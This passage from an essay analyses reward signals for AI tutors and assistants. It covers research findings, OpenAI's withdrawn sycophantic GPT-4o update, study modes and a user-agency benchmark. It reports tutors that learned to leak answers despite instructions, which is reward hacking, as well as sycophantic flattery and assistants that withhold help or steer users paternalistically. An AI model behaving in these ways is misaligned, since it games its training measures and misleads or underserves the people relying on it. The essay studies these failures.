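| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

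Without a penalty, the tutor learned to hand over the solution nearly every time, although it was instructed not to. A real language model thus behaved like the tutor in the invented example. Tutors with a low penalty also found less obvious ways to give away the answer, such as feeding the student fragments of it like "2+3=?".

A tutor can also avoid the penalty by giving too little help. When the researchers rewarded only the judges' approval and ignored the student's success, the tutor gave away few solutions (3.4 per cent), but success rose by only 7.6 points. A version of LearnLM gave away even fewer (0.9 per cent), and success rose by 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues think this version may withhold too much from students who need more direct help.

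These gains are a poor substitute for results from an unassisted test. The simulated student had access to the whole conversation when it answered, and the underlying model never changed, so the reward doesn't measure whether a student could solve a similar problem a week later. The researchers acknowledge this, and they did not test the tutor with real students.

In Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, the goal was more immediate. They scored each possible reply from a tutor as:

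score = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

In this formula, y is the predicted chance that the student's next message will be correct, and r is GPT-4o's rating of how well the reply teaches. The researchers usually set the weight λ to 0.5. They then trained a small model on pairs of replies to prefer the higher-scoring one.

The trained tutor raised the predicted chance of a correct response to 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for human tutors, mainly by asking for smaller, more concrete steps. In one conversation, a student is working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 a half-dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, which gave a predicted chance of 0.59. The trained tutor asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?", which gave 0.84.

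That may be a sensible next step for a confused student, but it also gives away which calculation to do. A tutor can nearly always make a correct reply more likely by asking for less. Scarlatos and colleagues included the teaching score partly to discourage this, and they report that most of the tutor's questions were more demanding. The reward still doesn't measure whether she would have found the step herself or could solve the next problem without having it broken up for her.

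Two university students compared the replies and, on average, ranked the trained tutor's highest. But their rankings of how likely each reply was to lead to a correct answer barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study did not test the tutor on real students, and GPT-3.5 simulated the students in the original conversations.

### Simulated people

These projects depend on simulated students because training takes so many conversations. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had 10,000 training problems and ran eight conversations on each one they used, so one pass through the whole set would take 80,000 conversations. A tutor trained this way will suit real students only if the simulated students behave like them.

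So far, simulated students don't behave like real ones. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two by having models predict what the student would write next at each point in conversations between middle-school students and human tutors on Eedi. Models given only instructions to act like a student gave too many correct answers and sounded too polished. When a tutor asked one student whether he was happy to enter his answer, he wrote "yes", while a simulated student wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

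The simulated students were worst at reproducing real students' mistakes. When a real student made an error, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions made the same one about 2 per cent of the time. Small models trained on real conversations did better on most measures but still reproduced only 5 to 8 per cent of the errors. Students are partly unpredictable, so no model could reproduce every error. But a tutor that practises on these simulated students will get little experience with the mistakes it most needs to handle, or with students like those who wrote "idk" to Khanmigo.

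A newer approach uses simulated users, whose thoughts and feelings are available to the software because it generates them. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that gives each user a personality, goals, worries and a mood, and updates them as the conversation goes on. An assistant called the Oracle, which can read all this, writes the replies. Another model then learns to imitate the Oracle from the conversation alone, so it has to infer what the user is thinking from what the user writes.

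The method has no reward. The trained model learns to do what the Oracle did, whether or not that would help a real person. The method made three open models much better at following users' preferences, by 27 to 41 percentage points on one test. Two of the models also improved on all three tests of reasoning about people's beliefs and actions, while the third got worse on two of them.

Wang and colleagues say the invented states are not measurements of real minds, and they tested the models on benchmarks instead of people. If the simulator assumes that hesitant students want reassurance, the Oracle will reassure them, and no simulated student will object that she wanted criticism. The same assumption seemed to make language models sycophantic in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

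### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Adding the ratings corresponds to increasing the weight on approval in the invented example.

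OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the model.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later said the release was "the wrong call".

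The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, and in the trial it looked at thumbs-ups, users' preferences and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to please people would do well on all of these. The expert testers were more useful because they were judging something other than whether users liked the model.

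OpenAI wrote this account within a week and described it as an early assessment. The account doesn't include an experiment that removed only the new ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy those ratings caused. It is still good evidence about the checks, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own mistake.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Like any delayed rating, a measure of long-term satisfaction helps only if users know by then how the advice turned out.

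### Four remedies and what they cost

Developers can make reward hacking harder by using better measures or by checking the result in a separate trial. Each remedy has drawbacks, and a tutor or its developer can get around it.

| Remedy | Main cost | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted tests | Lesson time and supervision | The tutor drills what is on the test |
| Delayed measures | Weeks of waiting | Weak students leave before the test |
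| Several measures at once | Somebody has to rank the goals | The tutor raises whichever measure is easiest |
| Held-out human trials | Months and many students | The developer reports only the best result |

An unassisted test would correct the worst error in the invented example, because students can't score well just by having seen the answers. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier project whose reward was each student's score on such a test after the course minus their score before it. But a tutor trained on one test will teach to that test. Even without such training, the tutoring systems in Kulik and Fletcher's review raised scores much more on tests written to match their lessons than on standardised ones. Using new questions each time makes drilling less effective, though somebody has to write them and check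 that they are equally hard.

Delaying the test by a few weeks also rewards the tutor for what students remember, but some students will have left by then, which can distort the average. Suppose 60 students in a class of 100 would score 80 on the later test and the other 40 would score 50, for an average of 68. If the tutor frustrates 20 of the weaker students so much that they quit, the average rises to 72.5, although nobody has learned more. A developer can prevent this by counting everyone who started and giving a low score to anyone who doesn't take the test.

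Using several measures can protect a goal that a tutor would sacrifice to maximise a single reward. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* judged a learned policy on learning, the number of assignments and dropout together, and found that it compared well with two simpler strategies. But if the measures are added together, a tutor can make up for poor teaching with high approval. It is safer to set a minimum for approval, so that students keep coming back, and then maximise learning. With a minimum of 0.6, both invented tutors would pass and the hint-giver would score higher on learning. This still requires an accurate measure of learning, and OpenAI's experience shows that adding a measure can do harm if it weakens the influence of a better one.

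A held-out trial tests the finished tutor on real students, using results that played no part in its training. In the Taipei trial, for example, the planner followed a pace of difficulty that the researchers had set, so it could not have learned to exploit the final exam. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues recommend thorough trials with real students before schools widely adopt any AI tutor, including one trained on simulated students.

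Such trials are too slow and expensive to run for every change. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Taipei, 0.15 standard deviations, a developer would need about 700 students in each group. The course in Taipei lasted five months, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. A company could also test many versions and publish only the best result. If it tested 20 versions that were no better than the old tutor, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would look significantly better by luck. Announcing in advance which version and which test will count mostly prevents this.

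Sycophancy benchmarks are much cheaper, and Kasneci and Kasneci propose using theirs to check tutors before release. A tutor that fails shouldn't reach students, but one that passes may only have learned to handle the kinds of pressure in the benchmark, especially if its developer trained it on similar conversations.

It is probably most practical to train on measures that are easy to collect and keep checking them against one that is harder to collect. For example, a tutor could pick one lesson in fifty at random and, a week later, give the student a similar problem to solve alone. The developer would keep the results out of training. Out of 100,000 lessons, 2,000 would get a follow-up, enough to estimate the success rate to within about 2 percentage points if nearly all the students took part. If the reward kept rising over several months but the follow-up results did not, the developer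 would have good reason to suspect that the tutor was learning to earn more reward without teaching any better.

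## Do the lessons hold for assistants that are not tutors?

A tutor can check its teaching by giving a student a similar problem to solve alone a week later. That check would make little sense for an assistant that has drafted a woman's complaint to her bank, because she wanted her money back and wasn't trying to learn to write complaints. Tutoring researchers assume an agreed goal, a test of whether the student has reached it, a limited subject, and a teacher and learner who signed up. General assistants usually lack most of these.

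### What a course provides

The case for withholding help depends on an agreed goal. Someone who asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula may want to go home earlier. Without information about the user's goal, the assistant can't determine whether struggling with the formula would be productive or only a nuisance.

An exam can show that students learned little from a tutor they liked. But if a man asks an assistant whether he should leave his job, and then leaves, he never finds out how staying would have gone. Developers still have good reason to distrust his approval, but they have no test as good as an exam to check it against. Some requests come with a test, such as whether a program runs, but that doesn't show whether the user could repair the program.

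Knowledge tracing needs a limited subject. A student uses each skill many times with an algebra tutor, but an assistant might get one question about tax and another about a rash, then nothing on either for a year. Its users also mostly ask questions instead of answering them. A request for a database query may come from someone who can't write one or from an expert who is tired of writing them, so the request is weak evidence of what the user knows.

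Baker's advice to give people good information and let them decide assumes that someone suitable is available to decide. In a school, that can be the teacher, but an adult using an assistant at home has nobody in that role. An employer can set rules for an assistant at work, but would do so mainly for its own benefit.

Unlike a student who enrols in algebra, someone who opens a chat window hasn't consented to go without hints. She can consent by telling the assistant that she is learning Python and doesn't want finished answers.

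The hazards carry over to other assistants better than the remedies do. An assistant that isn't a tutor can still flatter people or do work they wanted to learn to do. But most of the remedies, such as timed hints and unassisted tests, were designed for people trying to learn something specific.

### One coding request from three people

Suppose three people send an assistant the same request for a Python function that merges two sorted lists and removes duplicates. One is a student who has a paper exam in four days. Another is a programmer who has to deliver a program by five o'clock. The third doesn't say why she wants the function.

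If the student gets the finished function, she will probably learn less. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Reduces Student Coding Retention* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of New South Wales in which 55 computer science students did three introductory exercises in C, using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The students with ChatGPT scored 89 per cent on the exercises and the others 69 per cent. On recall questions immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41 per cent and the others 53. After 48 hours the scores were 39 and 52 per cent. The gap barely changed, so the ChatGPT group seems to have learned less rather than forgotten faster. The study was small, and it tested recall of facts about a program, not the ability to write a new one in an exam.

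Holding back would help the student only if she knows enough to make a start. A beginner might learn more from seeing the finished function with an explanation and then writing a similar one, as novices do from worked examples. So the assistant would need to know both that she has an exam and what she can already do.

Hints would not help the professional. She could probably write the function herself, and asking her what she has tried so far would take time she doesn't have. The assistant needs to know her deadline and how the function has to fit into her program. She might still want to understand the code if she will have to maintain it for years, but only she can say whether this afternoon is the time to learn it.

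If a person gives no reason, the assistant can guess or ask. The table compares the options by how many minutes the person would lose, using invented figures. A student who gets the code loses 30 minutes of practice that she will have to make up later, a professional who gets hints loses 15 minutes, and answering a question takes anyone one minute.

| Who is asking | Give the code | Give hints | Ask first |
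|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 30 | **0** | 1 |
| Professional | **0** | 15 | 1 |
| Unknown, 2% chance of a student | **0.6** | 14.7 | 1 |
| Unknown, 20% chance of a student | 6 | 12 | **1** |

With these numbers, asking is best whenever the chance that the person is a student is between about 3 and 93 per cent. Outside that range, the assistant can rely on inference, for example when the message includes "homework 3, question 2" or comes with thousands of lines of a company's code.

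A question causes a much longer delay when an assistant is working by itself and the user has gone to lunch. Once the delay would be more than ten minutes, guessing is always better than asking, and the best guess is to give the code unless there is more than a one-in-three chance that the user is a student. The assistant could reduce the harm from a wrong guess by offering a similar exercise along with the code.

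The student knows she has an exam, so the assistant can ask her what the code is for. She is much less likely to know whether a hint or a worked example would teach her more. The evidence from tutoring suggests that an assistant should ask people about their aims but rely on better evidence than their impressions when it chooses how to teach them.

### Reliance that a person would endorse

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values Anthropic tries to train into Claude, accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said that they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude is not in their interest. *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024), written earlier for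 Google DeepMind, is stricter and says that people's relationships with assistants must not rely on emotional or material dependence.

Askell and Carlsmith's standard gives sensible results in the coding example. The professional would endorse getting the code, and the student, if she thought about her exam, probably would not. An assistant following the standard would also have translated the man's letter to his landlord without giving him a German lesson he didn't want.

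The constitution also rules out giving someone a watered-down version of what she requested without telling her. If Claude decides to give the student a hint instead of the function, it should say that it is holding something back, so that she can object. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not to ask more questions than a simple task needs.

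This standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a person would endorse on reflection, and she may not have the facts that reflection requires. Because the Turkish students who used the plain chatbot didn't notice any harm, they would probably have endorsed using it, and so would many of the people who had adopted false beliefs in conversations with Claude. The standard therefore has to mean what a person would endorse if she knew the effects, and somebody else has to judge what those effects are.

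Relying on an assistant can also change what a person wants. After two years of having an assistant draft her emails, an employee who once hoped to write well might say that writing never mattered much to her. She may understand herself better now, or she may have lowered her hopes to match what she can still do. It isn't obvious which of her two views should count.

Anthropic also has a stake in these judgements, since people who rely on Claude tend to keep paying for it. Askell and Carlsmith say openly that Claude is important to the company's commercial success, and they acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of what the document describes.

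### Roles that users choose

Users could also tell an assistant what kind of help they want before they start. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. The user would choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. If the assistant pushed back, it would have to explain why by citing her stated goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it or switch modes.

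In the coding example, the professional would choose the concierge and the student the coach. The assistant would no longer have to guess, and the student would have agreed to be challenged. But Anderson and colleagues limit their proposal to personal guidance, such as advice on relationships and hard decisions, and think users' immediate preferences are a reasonable training target for coding. The student's request shows why subject is a poor basis for that limit. She wants to be able to write the code herself, so her immediate preference is a worse guide than that of the professional, who only wants the code.

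Relatively few people might choose to be challenged. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which Kumar and Anderson co-wrote, 148 undergraduates imagined messaging a chatbot about a personal problem and ranked three kinds of chatbot. Only a minority preferred the coach, whatever their level of trust in AI. The conversations were hypothetical, and a minority of an assistant's users could still be a great many people. But the companies could not count on an optional coach to protect most users.

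Companies could also let users choose the kind of help instead of a whole role. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with writing about gratitude, suggests letting people choose between reflective questions, help with ideas and suggested wording. People who used more of the AI's wording felt less in control of what they wrote, but this is only a correlation. People who felt less involved from the start may have accepted more suggestions.

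A mode can also stop suiting the person who chose it. Someone might pick the collaborator mode to develop a business idea and, a week later, be sleeping badly and growing more certain of the idea on weak evidence. Anderson and colleagues want the assistant to watch for such patterns, slow the conversation down, point out what it has noticed and ask whether the user would like a different mode. The assistant would have to detect distress or dependence from the user's messages to do this. Letting users choose a mode therefore reduces how much an assistant has to infer about them, but it still has to infer some things.

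### Asking about regret later

Anderson and colleagues would judge a well-being mode by what happens after the conversation. Companies would contact users who had agreed to a follow-up days or weeks later, and measure their regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. At first, companies would use the results only to evaluate the assistant. They would use them to train it only once researchers had validated the measures.

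Their example is a person who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in her. "They're probably just busy" may be a good reply once, but repeating it over several weeks can keep her from facing the truth. Ratings of single replies would never show this, though her regret a month later might.

Regret takes time to appear, so Anderson and colleagues also describe faster signals. Developers could score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping a person tolerate uncertainty. They could also train a model to predict a conversation's outcome from part of it. Both signals would be proxy rewards, and so open to reward hacking.

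Like other delayed ratings, regret is informative only once people know how the advice turned out. They may also regret good advice that failed through bad luck. Training on regret could make an assistant too cautious. If it talked everyone out of opening a café, few might report regret, because they would never find out whether their café would have succeeded. Measuring people's progress towards their goals as well would reveal some of this excess caution.

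### Study modes

Students can already choose a more restrained assistant. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a setting in which ChatGPT works through problems step by step instead of just giving answers. Anthropic's Learning Mode and Google's Guided Learning are similar. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reports that the organisation Common Sense asked ChatGPT for a paragraph with a few typos, so that it would sound like a ninth-grade student. Ordinary ChatGPT wrote the paragraph, but in study mode it declined and offered to work on it together.

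OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised trial of study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. OpenAI assigned the students to one of two versions of study mode or to ordinary online resources without AI. Students with study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics but showed no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

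These were early results from a company testing its own product. The trial also had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether study mode's restraint helped or whether any AI would have done as well. OpenAI concluded that exam scores alone were too narrow a measure and is developing a broader one, which it is studying with nearly 20,000 Estonian students. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. The worry is fair, but following students for several months would also address a common criticism of short trials.

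Contractor and Reyes describe a trial at the University of Nottingham in which 572 students had a short lesson in Esperanto and then practised for about 20 minutes. Compared with web browsing, unrestricted ChatGPT made almost no difference to their scores on an unassisted test (0.09 standard deviations). ChatGPT with brief written advice on how to use it for learning raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations. Advice on using an assistant can therefore make a large difference, at least in a supervised session with nothing else to do.

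In a study of 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, some used Google's Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the others continued with ordinary teaching. Contractor and Reyes estimated a gain of 0.26 standard deviations on an unassisted test. But the lessons were part of the school timetable, so the result doesn't show what happens when students have to turn the mode on themselves.

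The evidence on voluntary use is less encouraging. Even in OpenAI's timed sessions, some students used study mode much more than others. In the Maryland trial, only two professors ended the term with their assistant's guiding setting switched on. A critic's post, *Another death in the AI-in-education family*, reports that study mode disappeared from ChatGPT's menu in 2026. OpenAI's James Donovan reportedly said ChatGPT would instead detect when students were studying and hold back answers. Companies seldom hide features that many people use, so the change suggests few students had been turning study mode on. A more recent OpenAI help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, shows it in the menu again.

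Students who do turn it on may still get answers they were trying to avoid. *TeachLM* (2025), a paper by the developers of a rival model, reports that in dozens of trials all three companies' modes often gave away answers and missed the learner's context. The evaluation was informal and the models are now old, but OpenAI's help page still warns that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer. Anderson and colleagues expect this kind of problem when a company adds instructions to a model it has trained to please people, because the instructions conflict with the training.

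### Measuring support for users' agency

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to measure whether assistants support people's agency, defined as the capacity to shape one's future by taking action. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 test messages for each of six behaviours, and another model, o3, scored the replies. Every reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. For example, if a statistics student asks for guidance without a direct explanation, a reply that gives her the full solution loses seven points. The table shows the average scores of 20 models.

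| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 12.8% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a learner without giving the answer | 30.5% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim nobody asked about | 30.7% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become a partner or personal adviser | 37.2% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 38.7% |
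| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual values | 41.6% |

The low score for encouraging learning is surprising because the simulated users had said they didn't want the answer, so the assistants didn't have to infer it. A typical reply still explained every step and then stated the answer. All 20 models are more than a year old, and current assistants may do much better. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that more capable models were not consistently more supportive, which is a reason to test current assistants rather than assume they have improved.

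The scores are also uncertain. When 468 people assessed 900 of the replies, their average scores agreed moderately well with o3's, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.29 on whether the replies encouraged learning. The benchmark had no real learners, so it can't show which replies would have helped someone learn.

Some of the scoring depends on contested views about what is good for people. A user who is too stressed to make a decision may ask the assistant to make it for her, but the assistant loses points if it does. On reflection, she might well endorse that kind of reliance. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users could reasonably prefer an assistant with lower scores. An experienced user, for instance, may know that her question is vague and want a best guess instead of a question. Every prompt in the test of clarifying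 questions leaves out crucial information, so an assistant that asked every user clarifying questions, even unnecessary ones, could still do well on that test.

An overall score can hide paternalism too. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at accepting unusual values, averaging 23.3 per cent. In those tests, the user might care more about palindromic numbers than about money, and the assistant lost points for steering her towards money.

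### Users who choose badly and companies that choose for them

Letting users choose their mode helps people whose self-control fails the least. A student can leave study mode by pressing Backspace in the message box, and she is most likely to do so late at night, when she is stuck and her homework is due. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, that temptation leaves her worse off even on nights when she resists it. As with other commitments, the students who most need a coach may be the least likely to choose one.

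The same weakness makes asking less useful. Suppose that four in ten students, asked whether they want code or hints, give in and choose the code. With the invented figures from the coding example, asking is best only when the chance that the person is a student is between about 6 and 52 per cent. Above that, giving hints without asking would save more time on average. But this calculation counts only minutes. It leaves out an adult's interest in deciding for herself, which a company overrides if it restricts her help without her agreement.

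OpenAI already makes some of these choices for teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17, or whom OpenAI's software predicts to be under 18, automatically gets a separate version of ChatGPT. OpenAI says this version can recognise when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment and redirect them to study mode. That is easier to justify for a fourteen-year-old than for an adult, because other people already make some decisions about a fourteen-year-old's education. But adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers also get this version and have to verify their age to leave it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

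A company has a weaker claim than a teacher to restrict an adult for her own good. It doesn't know her plans, she can't easily argue with it, and it earns money from how she uses its product. Still, it can't avoid influencing her, since even an assistant that always hands over the code follows a default the company chose, perhaps because users like it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that even optional modes can steer people through defaults and labels, and want companies to audit those too. The company can at least tell users what the default is for and make it easy to change.

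A commitment the user makes in advance would partly answer both objections. Teenagers or their parents can set Study Hours, when ChatGPT starts new conversations in study mode, although a student can get around this by continuing an old conversation. An adult could have a stricter version. The student learning Python might choose the coach until her exam and agree that switching it off would take a day. She could still change her mind, but not in a moment of frustration. The delay would have to apply only to her Python exercises, so she could still get urgent help with something else.

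Someone who wrongly believes she is learning from finished answers still won't sign up. If she is an adult, the assistant can tell her that people who practise this way often do worse on their own, and offer her a problem to try without help. If she still wants the code, the assistant should give it to her.
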